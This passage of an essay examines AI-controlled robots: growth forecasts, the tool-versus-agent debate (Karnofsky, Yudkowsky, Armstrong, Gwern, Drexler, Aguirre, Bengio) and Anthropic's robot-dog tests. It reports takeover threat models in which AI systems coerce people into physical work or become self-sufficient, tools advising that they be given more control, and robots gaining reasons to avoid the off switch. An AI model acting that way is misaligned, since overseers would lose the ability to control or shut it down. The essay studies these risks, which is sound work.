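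Market researchers count about half as many. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research data that give AgiBot 9,700 robots and 43.1% of the market, which implies about 22,500 worldwide. Another market researcher, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 and forecast 60,000 for the year, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid. By any of them, output is growing very fast, since Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) gives a total of about 13,000 for the previous year. Still, An ninh Thủ đô notes that relatively few of these robots do economically productive work.

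Raising output from 100,000 robots a year to a billion, about one for every eight people alive, is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time to reach a billion a year |
|---|---|
| One year throughout | 13.3 years |
| Four months throughout | 4.4 years |
| One year at first, halved after every three doublings | 5.7 years |

The last row uses a middle value from Davidson and Hadshar's range for acceleration. The disputed production figures hardly matter here, because starting from 60,000 adds less than one doubling. The doubling time matters far more, and the current boom is poor evidence of how fast robots would multiply once they had to make the motors, mines and power stations too. Production may double two or three times in 2026 alone, but people are building these robots with parts from a vastly larger economy.

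### What could slow the growth

Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. Binder estimates that even if copper, nickel and zinc took two or three times as much equipment to extract, his growth rate would fall by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is about 1% of output. Oil is a tighter constraint, since building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

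Advanced chips may be a harder problem than metals. One reader of Binder's analysis argued that making them is so slow and complex that money alone might not speed it up. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra disagree about whether robots can do the work at all. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, thinks robot hands are far from matching human ones and that robots break down too often to be worth their cost. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, suspects that the main obstacle is the software that controls the robots. Binder sides with her, and adds that factory work requires nimble fingers only because people designed factories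 for human workers. Lee partly agrees, since he thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if the machines they used had bigger knobs.

Lee's stronger point is that robots may do 99% of a job and still need a person for the rest. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because the people freed from the other nineteen tasks could help with the one that remained. But this assumes that the freed workers know how to do the remaining tasks and can get to where the work is, which in Lee's example is a mine in Chile.

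Regulation could also slow this growth. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, notes that robots run by general AI models are mostly still at the research, pilot or early commercial stage, and that safety certification, installation and maintenance hold back their spread. Binder thinks laws will delay the growth without stopping it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. Recent restrictions fit his view fairly well. The United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids in July 2026, and China will soon require export licences for some legged robots, but both governments still want robots of their own.

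### Who would be giving the orders

None of these growth rates depends on robots having autonomous goals. The factories in Davidson and Hadshar's second stage are "fully autonomous" only in the sense that they operate without human workers. Davidson and Hadshar mention two designs for the self-copying machines of the third stage. The machines might have built-in instincts that make them stop copying themselves under certain conditions and start building other things, or they might take instructions from AI systems. An instinct to multiply is an autonomous goal, and a dangerous one if the stopping condition fails. The second design needs only machines that follow instructions, and these remain tools if people direct the AI systems that instruct them.

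If production doubled every year and the number of managers stayed the same, each manager would be responsible for about a thousand times as much production after ten years. People could still decide what the economy is for and how much of its output to reinvest, but AI systems would have to make nearly all the other decisions, including where to mine and which factory to build next.

Requiring human approval for large projects need not slow growth much. Waiting for approval affects growth in the same way as slow construction, and Binder finds that output still doubles in well under two years after he allows for construction delays. The pressure to drop the requirement would come from competitors. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which companies run entirely by AI gradually drive those that rely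 on human decisions out of business.

Another of Binder's readers asked who would want all this output, since people still in control were unlikely to buy a car every other day. One reply was that they might use it for an arms race, which has no natural end. It seems plausible that obedient robots could multiply far beyond consumer demand this way. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, and that rulers who no longer needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race. Even a perfect restriction to tool use would not address these problems, because it ensures that people set the robots' goals but does not determine which people.

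### Whether withholding robots would limit the danger

If AI systems need people to keep the power on, they have a strong reason not to kill everyone. In a January 2026 post, Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep running and copying itself after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into chips and house them in new buildings. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years.

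Lee and Cotra disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects that by then companies will have trained AI to do much of that work, because it is profitable, and that AI systems will be better at working out the rest by trial and error.

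Withholding robots from AI systems would delay their self-sufficiency, perhaps for a long time. This would protect against a catastrophe in which AI systems kill everyone and carry on without us. It would protect us less from a system that acts without regard for its own survival, and Cotra herself says AI systems might take over the world while still relying on people for physical work.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems without bodies could get physical work done. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems as able as people have turned against us, and estimates that the first company to build one could run several hundred million copies. They could earn money online, then pay, persuade or threaten people into renting property, running servers and building weapons for them. He compares them to a huge population of skilled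 people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about them. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people also do physical work for AI systems, but peacefully, and this is supposed to raise output tenfold without any advanced robots.

People hired by an AI system can refuse or go to the police, so it matters how many of them the system would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee thinks a society of people taking orders from an AI through earpieces will become possible a decade or more before robots can replace them. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, though, and hopes they wouldn't tolerate it. Withholding robots from AI systems seems worthwhile mainly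 as a way to keep the number of people they need high.

A complete ban would mean giving up most of the benefits. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), proposes the narrower approach of encouraging specialised designs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They are most worried about robots that combine mobility, dexterity and powerful onboard computers with highly capable AI. They admit that few if any comprehensive restrictions of this sort would avoid harming a country's economy. Specialisation would limit what a hijacker could do with a household robot, since a machine that can only fold laundry would be of little use in combat. It would do much less to prevent self-sufficiency, because a network of factories can copy itself even if every machine in it does only one job.

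## Proposals for AI that advises or predicts instead of acting

Vermeer and colleagues would limit what robots can physically do. An older proposal would instead limit the AI to working out what should happen, and people would carry it out. The dispute over this idea began in 2012 among writers who mostly had computer programs in mind, and several of their arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to a robot that has to do a physical task, such as clearing a table.

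### A program that shows its plan and stops

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a small research group. The group studied how to give a powerful AI agent goals that would remain safe for people, and Karnofsky complained that it had overlooked an easier option. In the relevant passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, his example is Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver is free to change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky's general definition, slightly simplified, is:

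- tool: find the action A that makes P largest, given the data D; then describe A, its likely effects and the alternatives
- agent: find the action A that makes P largest, given the data D; then carry out A

Here P is whatever the user wants more of. Karnofsky thinks programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software and leave out the execution. The tool version has no instruction to make P large in the world, so he sees no reason to expect it to trick anyone, although it might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first. He distinguishes such a tool from an *oracle*, which in the discussions he had seen meant an AI with its own goals that people confine and question.

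Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act to gather data. He answers that it can treat its existing data set as fixed and recommend collecting more data where that would help. People could stop reviewing particular steps once they had seen those steps work.

A kitchen robot in tool mode would display "plates first, then glasses" and its owner would clear the table. Engineers could easily build the planner this way, since Shi and colleagues' planner already writes its commands in words. A programmer could have the control policy print the fourteen numbers it produces at each step, but nobody could use them. The definition also assumes that D stays fixed while the program finds the best action, whereas closed-loop control needs new data that only the last movement can supply. The robot can't detect how a plate sits in the gripper until the gripper has begun to close. Karnofsky's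 two steps can therefore be usefully separated for the plan but not for the movement.

### Yudkowsky's reply

A month later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "show people the plan" sounds simple only because it is in English, and that somebody would still have to write the program. A planner can't score every plan. Twenty objects can be removed from a table in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, even without counting the different ways to grip them. The planner has to search by rules of thumb, so what it finds depends on those rules as well as on P.

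An AI that only advises also has to explain its advice. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations, too many for a person to review. Designers create new problems if they reward a program for plans that people find convincing or for predictions that prove accurate. Yudkowsky warns of self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a program might tell a host that the party will end early, so the host starts stacking chairs and the guests go home.

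These objections matter little for a single table, because the owner can check the plan "plates first, then glasses" at a glance. They would matter much more to somebody running automated factories, who might receive plans for more factories than they could visit.

Yudkowsky also disputes Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of advice. Cars correct skids without waiting for the driver's approval, and factory robots carry out movements themselves instead of suggesting them to workers. This is a strong point for robots, since people usually build them to do physical work that nobody wants to do.

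The bracelet is no longer so absurd, though. In the first stage of the industrial growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI systems direct workers but leave every action to people, so they could be tools by Karnofsky's definition. Yet a worker who has to follow every instruction decides almost nothing, and a manager who relies on the same system may not decide much more. People who carry out an AI's advice stay in charge only if they can judge that advice and are free to refuse it.

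In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described a more detailed procedure. People would have the program print its plan and answer questions about the likely effects, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, carry out the plan by other means, and repeat. Once they were confident in its plans, they could automate more. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could read how AIXI, the theoretical design Karnofsky had used as his example, represented the world, so nobody would know what its plans were about. A kitchen robot whose planner uses ordinary words has less of this problem, and its owner could follow Karnofsky's procedure. After fifty dinners, the owner might let the robot take plates without asking, and after a hundred, glasses. The robot would then be an agent by Karnofsky's own definition, and the owner would have made it one carefully, by following his procedure.

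### When the best advice is to let the machine act

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagines asking a tool to prevent human suffering. The tool offers two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person can reject the first plan, which is the obvious attraction of requiring human approval before a plan is carried out.

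Two years later, *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) described a plan that would be harder to reject. If someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone using it. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool, the better the plan. The plan might also be disguised as a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or as a way of getting people to consult the tool constantly and do as it says.

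An AI that only advises could, without any malice, recommend that it be given more control. If a kitchen program can only advise on how to keep the table clear, and there are unused robot arms in the cupboard, "connect me to the arms" is honest and probably excellent advice. The same reasoning applies to a robot that already has arms and to anything it doesn't yet control. It would keep the table clear more reliably if it also controlled the door lock, the shopping account and the child's bedtime. The owner can refuse each request, but each may be sensible on its own.

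Armstrong calls the argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier, related one of his, and in the comments he accepts that he has shown it only for a toy case. One commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent to continue the task, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" does not limit what the plan contains. Both are right, because the commenter's instruction limits the task, while Armstrong's limits only how long the program runs.

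A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original post described how his tools become agents. He first writes a program that answers a question. Once its answers are reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible, and it ends up running in the background. He learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and the results still surprised him. Household robots seem more likely to gain autonomy this way than by scheming for it. An owner who has to approve the same sensible plan every evening might tire of doing so and look for a setting that turns the approval step off.

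### The cost of waiting for a person

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools commercially and also become more intelligent. The commercial argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person takes up a fixed share of the time, then however fast the machine becomes:

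- greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (the person's share of the total time)

If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. As the machine improves, its owner gains more by replacing the supervisor, perhaps even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

Human checking can also stop improving a machine's work. In "advanced chess", where human players use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. Gwern says that by about 2007, the players' own mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People who check a machine's work lose the skill to do so, and they check less as they come to trust it more.

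How far this applies to robots depends on which decision the person still makes. Suppose the kitchen robot clears the table in thirty steps over four minutes, making ten corrections a second, and its owner takes ten seconds to give each approval.

| What the owner approves | Time spent waiting | Total time | Speed-up if the owner steps aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan, once | 10 seconds | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 1.04 times |
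| Each of the 30 steps | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.25 times |
| Each of 2,400 corrections | 6 hours 40 minutes | 6 hours 44 minutes | 101 times |

The last row is unrealistic, because the robot would drop the first plate long before the owner had approved anything. Gwern's commercial argument is even stronger for a robot's individual movements than for trading, since delaying them ruins the work as well as slowing it. The argument is much weaker for the robot's goal or whole plan. Lifting plates is slow, so ten seconds of thought makes almost no difference, whereas the same delay would ruin a trade in a market that moves within microseconds.

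The advantage shrinks as robots get faster. If the same robot could clear the table in 24 seconds, a single approval would take up nearly 30% of the total time. The advantage also shrinks when one person oversees many robots. If each robot's task takes four minutes and each plan takes ten seconds to approve, one person working without a break could keep up with about 25 robots.

Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters, such as someone hacking a whole fleet, may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. In Gwern's view, users want results, and advice is a poor substitute. People ask for directions, for example, because they want to get somewhere. A household that buys a robot has already chosen results over advice, since it could have had advice about clearing tables for free.

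### Learning by choosing what to try

Gwern's other argument is that the ability to act makes a system better at learning and thinking, even when its job is only to answer questions. It starts from a simple comparison. An agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can always decline to act. Its best result is therefore at least as good:

- best result with answers and actions ≥ best result with answers alone

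Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. A condition that matters more for control is that "best" means best by the measure the designers gave the system. The robot that threw away the flowers did very well when measured by bare surfaces. A version that could only point at the flowers would have done worse by that measure but better by the owner's.

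The rest of the argument concerns choices inside the system. A neural network can choose which part of an image to examine closely and how long to compute before answering. During training, software can choose which examples to use next, how strongly to adjust the network and what design the network should have. Gwern cites many experiments in which giving a system such choices improved it.

A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Say a robot has to learn how far a plate can stick out over the edge of a table before it tips, and each try shows only whether the plate tipped. To find the tipping point to within a thousandth of the range, the robot needs on the order of a thousand tries at random positions. It needs only ten if it always tries the position halfway between the furthest safe one and the nearest unsafe one, because each try halves the remaining range and 2¹⁰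 is about a thousand.

Some skills may be learnable only through trial and error. Gwern points out that a collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, since a grip takes a long series of well-judged movements. The system has to make its best attempt, learn from the outcome and try again. Recordings of skilled people contain hardly any examples of how to recover from the stupidest mistakes, because experts avoid making them. Go programs trained only on human games could go badly wrong when an opponent played something no human would. A robot that has only seen people carry glasses properly may fail in the same way when a glass starts to tilt.

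This applies especially to robot movement, although practice is harder for a robot than for a program. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, first learned to predict human moves and then rose above professional level by playing against itself. A robot learning to handle real glasses has to practise in real time and will break some of them. Simulators help to the extent that they model glass accurately. Gwern admits that learning by trial and reward is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and calls it only the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

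Nearly all the choices Gwern lists concern how to carry out a task. A robot can choose where to look, how long to compute and which grip to try next, even when a person has assigned it the task of lifting a plate and can end the practice at any moment. Castelfranchi called this executive autonomy, and a robot restricted to tool use can have plenty of it. The learning argument therefore refutes the proposal that AI should only advise, but gives much less reason to let machines choose their goals. The main exception is the choice of practice tasks.

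### Many services with limits

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different division in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observes that studies of very advanced AI usually treat it as the mind of a single rational agent. His report instead examines how people produce AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they will make possible. He expects a growing collection of services, each of which does some kind of task.

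The idea goes beyond a list of specialised programs because research and development is itself a set of tasks that AI can automate, including the work of creating new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence". Together, the services could then learn to do anything people need without any single system pursuing goals across all of them. Agents would still exist, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject (Pablo, 2022) quotes a description of them as "a class of service-providing products" that people may order or not.

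Limits keep an AI service under control. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. This suits robots far better than Karnofsky's tool mode because it permits action. To clear a table, one service could recognise the dishes, another could plan the order in which to move them, and a third could move the robot's arms, all limited to that table and to fifteen minutes. Each could be better than any person at its part. When the table was clear or the time was up, no part of the system would still be pursuing a goal.

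The main objection is that competition will join the services together. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted by Gwern, argues that the economy contains too many kinds of task for people to write special software for each, that the tasks would change before the software was finished, and that software able to discover new tasks for itself would have a great advantage. At home, the change would be undramatic. A family with separate services for tables, laundry and shopping might get tired of starting each one and buy a program that starts all three with the instruction to keep the house in order. Each service would still have its limits, but the program calling on them would have none, and over a year it would use all their abilities to pursue a single open-ended goal.

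Drexler expected AI services to win economically. PaLM-E's gains from mixed training data are evidence against training robots narrowly, but a broadly trained model can still be given a narrow job, just as a family doctor can be asked to look only at a knee. If bounded tasks survive competition, they will probably take this form, with one general model given a new, limited assignment each time.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

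In 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, revived the term "tool AI" with a much wider meaning. His essay *Keep the Future Human* calls on governments to prevent AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Nearly everything else counts as tool AI. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples with just one of these properties, including an auction bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go program AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would take major efforts to manage. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe, only that they are not inherently unsafe, like a chainsaw as opposed to a pet tiger.

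Aguirre's scheme would allow a robot that only clears tables, even if it were fully autonomous and better at the job than any waiter. It would also allow, with more safeguards, a household robot that could attempt any chore about as well as a clumsy teenager, because that robot would be general and autonomous but not very capable. It would not allow a robot under the continuous control of a model that outperformed people at nearly everything and acted autonomously. The "puppeteer" arrangement that Isola describes moves closer to this prohibited case whenever the language model improves, even if the robot itself doesn't change.

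A footnote in Aguirre's chapter shows why the boundary could be hard to keep for robots. Fairly small AI systems can drive fairly well, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world, even though the task looks narrow. Clearing a table is similar, because a robot needs to know about guests and phones to know that the half-full glass belongs to the guest on the phone. Makers who want a narrow robot to be dependable therefore have reason to put a general model in it, and Aguirre notes that greatly increasing any one of the properties tends to increase the others.

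He also wants people to make the important decisions. Where a system acts by itself, he wants its makers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and to justify that number. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof about the program, such as a proof that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and a program that cuts power to the motors can be short, so this part looks achievable. But proving that the robot's arms will never crush a hand would require someone to first describe hands and kitchens mathematically.

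Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, defines tool AI even more loosely in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He counts autonomous driving as tool AI. He also counts today's military AI, on the grounds that military leaders don't want to lose control of their technology, but their wish for control is poor evidence that they have it. By this definition the kitchen robot may be as autonomous, general and clever as its makers like, and whether it counts as tool AI depends almost entirely on whether people can control it.

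Tegmark's test is a set of national safety standards that become stricter as the possible harm grows, as existing standards do from hammers to fentanyl. He cites the rule that jet engines must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, or one failure in a million hours. If a million kitchen robots failed at that rate and each worked an hour a day, about one would fail each day. Proving with 95% confidence that the robots met the limit, by trial alone, would take roughly three million hours without a failure, or four months of continuous work for a thousand robots, and the trial might have to be repeated after a software update.

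These proposals have wide support, though it may not be strong. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published a scenario of a tool AI future based on interviews with experts. Nearly all of them preferred such a future, at least for the near term, but Foresight had the impression that most saw it as an interim arrangement. A commenter reported that in his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents, though his question implied a permanent ban. In Foresight's scenario, citizens also receive dividends from robot fleets and automated factories, so Foresight evidently didn't take tool AI to mean leaving physical work to people.

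### A scientist that only predicts

The current proposal closest to Karnofsky's idea comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LessWrong's *Tool AI* index lists a May 2023 post about his case for tool AI and for a ban on "executive AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, in which one part generates theories to explain observations and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts give probabilities instead of definite answers. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

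Scientist AI is meant to address a weakness of today's language models, which learn largely by imitating what people write. People pursue goals, so a good imitation of them can too. Gwern thought the danger of agents arising inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate an agent very well. Scientist AI is supposed to explain why somebody would write a sentence without adopting the writer's aims.

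On its own, a Scientist AI could no more clear a table than Google Maps could drive a car. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for systems that do act. In the kitchen, the robot's planner would propose a step and the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm:

- allow the step only if P(harm | step, situation) < the limit that people have set

A proposal to carry a boiling pan past a toddler would fail the test, and the robot would have to wait or find another way. The robot is still an agent in Karnofsky's sense, but a predictor that doesn't have the robot's task as a goal can now block its actions.

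The guardrail has the same time constraints as a human supervisor. It can assess plans and perhaps individual steps, but unless it is very fast it can't assess each correction of the grip, so a fixed limit on speed and force would have to cover those. It is also harder to notice when the guardrail blocks a safe step than when it allows a harmful one, because the harm is visible but a blocked step leaves no evidence of what would have happened. If a robot keeps refusing to carry soup, its owner can't tell from the refusals whether carrying it would have been safe.

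### Bounded tasks for a machine that has to move

A robot that only gives advice does nothing a screen couldn't do. Drexler's version of the old proposal is the one that still applies to robots that do physical work. Under it, people assign a specific result and limit the time, space, force and money the robot may use to achieve it. Karnofsky's reviewable plans, Bengio's guardrail and Aguirre's guarantees can all work within those limits. The guarantees are easier to give for a robot that works at one table than for one that works throughout a household.

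If a robot is ordered to keep the table clear while the child keeps putting toys on it, holding the kitchen door shut helps all evening, and so does staying switched on. If the order is to clear the table by nine, neither helps after nine. A limit of this kind weakens instrumental goals without forbidding them by name, which is useful because nobody can list them all in advance. It doesn't remove them, because at ten to nine the robot can still have a reason to avoid the off switch. The strength of that reason depends on a calculation that comes up again in the robot dog example.

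A limit on the task also doesn't restrict what the robot leaves behind. One commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post imagined a machine that has to solve a problem as cheaply as possible and sells a part of itself that it doesn't need today, although its owner will need that part tomorrow. Similarly, a robot that has to finish the dishes by nine o'clock might put the dirty plates in with the clean ones. Another commenter there distinguished stopping a program from ensuring that it has little effect afterwards. The second is much harder to specify, and people would have to ensure it partly by inspection, such as by checking the cupboard occasionally.

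Stopping a robot has physical consequences. A chatbot can halt mid-sentence, but a robot that loses power while holding a pot of soup may drop it, and one that walks on two legs may fall over. The robot therefore needs permission to make a few last movements, to set things down and step back, and those movements need their own time limit. The timer that enforces this limit should be outside the planner, so that the planner can't extend it by reinterpreting a deadline such as "nine o'clock".

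The restriction is only a small inconvenience as long as somebody is willing to give the order each evening. If the owner sets the order to repeat, the robot remains a tool because the owner can cancel the order, but the deadline gives less protection if the plan for one evening can take the next evening's table into account. Designers can keep the evenings separate by scoring each one on its own and erasing the planner's memory overnight, though someone would then have to tell the robot every day where the big bowl goes.

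## Language models operating robots: Anthropic's tests of 2025 and 2026

Restricting a robot to a task does not determine how much of that task it can do by itself. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested this on machines ranging from a robot dog to a simulated humanoid. People assigned every goal, such as fetching a ball or putting a plate on a stove, so the results measure ability. They don't show whether a model would pursue a goal that nobody assigned. Other researchers' shutdown tests with the same type of robot dog are more relevant to that question.

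### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight employees with little experience of robots tried to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned four of them to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that had only the internet. Each team first used the manufacturer's controller to get used to the robot. Then they had to connect their laptops to it, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball. Finally, they had to write a program that would find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

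The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers eventually gave it a hint. After connecting, that team wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude, but the program was clumsier to use. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. Two teams on one day are a very small sample, and Anthropic's staff use Claude so much that losing it probably slowed them more than it would slow most people.

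The most dangerous moment of the day came when the team with Claude made an arithmetic mistake and instructed its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, though the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. People had assigned the goal and the robot was carrying it out exactly, so restricting it to assigned goals would not have prevented the near-collision.

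Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the job alone: in Anthropic's trials beforehand, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, a sequel published the following June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Claude took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

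Those four tasks were largely programming, and Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball but could not control the nudges well enough to bring the ball back. With some practice, the volunteers had learned to do this with a hand controller by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next push. Like Claude, though, they had failed to write a program that did it. A colleague with more robotics experience succeeded, so the robot was capable of the task.

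### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve language models from five companies on a much wider range of machines, mostly in simulation. The machines included simple devices such as a pole that has to be kept upright, a fixed robot arm with seven joints, the twelve-joint robot dog from Project Fetch, and a humanoid with 29 joints. The researchers connected the models to these machines in four ways.

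| Connection | What the language model supplies | What drives the joints | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Every force, or every small movement of the gripper | The model's own numbers | At best 5.5% success on kitchen tasks with the arm |
| Programmatic control | A short program | The program | Several models balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds |
| Training a policy | A reward and a training set-up | The network that results | No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor |
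| Policy control | Commands such as speed and direction | A network that people had already trained | At best 54 points out of 100 on navigation with the robot dog |

The robot's body and the way the model was connected to it affected the scores as much as the choice of model did. When controlling the arm directly, the model received pictures and readings from force sensors in the gripper after each movement, then gave seven numbers for the next one. It was given tasks such as "put the plate on the stove". Claude Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), while many models never succeeded. Newer models tended to get further before failing, more often reaching and touching the right object.

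Navigation went better because a trained network controlled the walking. The model received images from the robot's camera and set its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. That was enough for simple tasks, such as finding a table marked with a blue X, but models lost track of where the robot was. On a long course where they had to plan the route in advance from a map, neither of the two models tested finished even once after twenty practice runs.

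On the physical robot dog, every model failed to complete one loop of the office corridors. Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that a small trash can was off to one side when it was straight ahead, and the robot caught its leg in the can and dragged it for a couple of metres. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table with the blue X reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. In both cases the model was still working towards the assigned goal but had misjudged where things were, although a bystander might have thought the robot had its own agenda.

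### When the model supervises a VLA

Berman and colleagues also had the models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA. At each step MolmoAct proposed an arm movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it. Every model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm directly. But on forty standard tasks, every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse here than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

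Berman and colleagues devised three new tasks at which MolmoAct always failed, to test whether a supervisor helps when the VLA is wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as before, so their earlier agreement depended little on the quality of the proposals. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overrode MolmoAct more often and had some success. Only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of the tasks. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the exact shares are uncertain.

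A supervisor improves results only where its judgment is better than that of the system it supervises, as some chess players learned when they replaced their computers' moves with worse ones. Likewise, a person who overrides a robot's competent policy whenever a movement looks odd will make the robot perform worse, while one who always accepts its movements contributes nothing.

Later language models seem to be better at this. In *Harness VLA* (2026), GPT-5.5 steered VLAs that received no further training to success in 72.1% of attempts on LIBERO-Pro, which is related to the tests Berman and colleagues used. With GPT-6 Astra, success rose to 92.6%. An owner could get such an improvement without changing anything in the robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports large gains when the model reviewed and refined a VLA's proposals before the robot carried them out. This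 took a lot of computing, but less when the model reviewed longer stretches of movement at a time.

### Why balance cannot wait for the model

Real-time control of a legged robot takes about one command every 12 milliseconds. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested gave one every 2.5 to 5 seconds when they answered without extended reasoning, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With a lot of reasoning, a single turn typically took 15 to 60 seconds. A real robot can't be paused as it falls, but Berman and colleagues paused the simulator whenever a model was working out a command for the legs, so that they could measure ability separately from speed.

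Some simple physics shows what the delay means. A stiff robot with its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor tips over like a broomstick standing on end, and its lean doubles about every 0.19 seconds:

- lean after t seconds ≈ starting lean × 2^(t ÷ 0.19)

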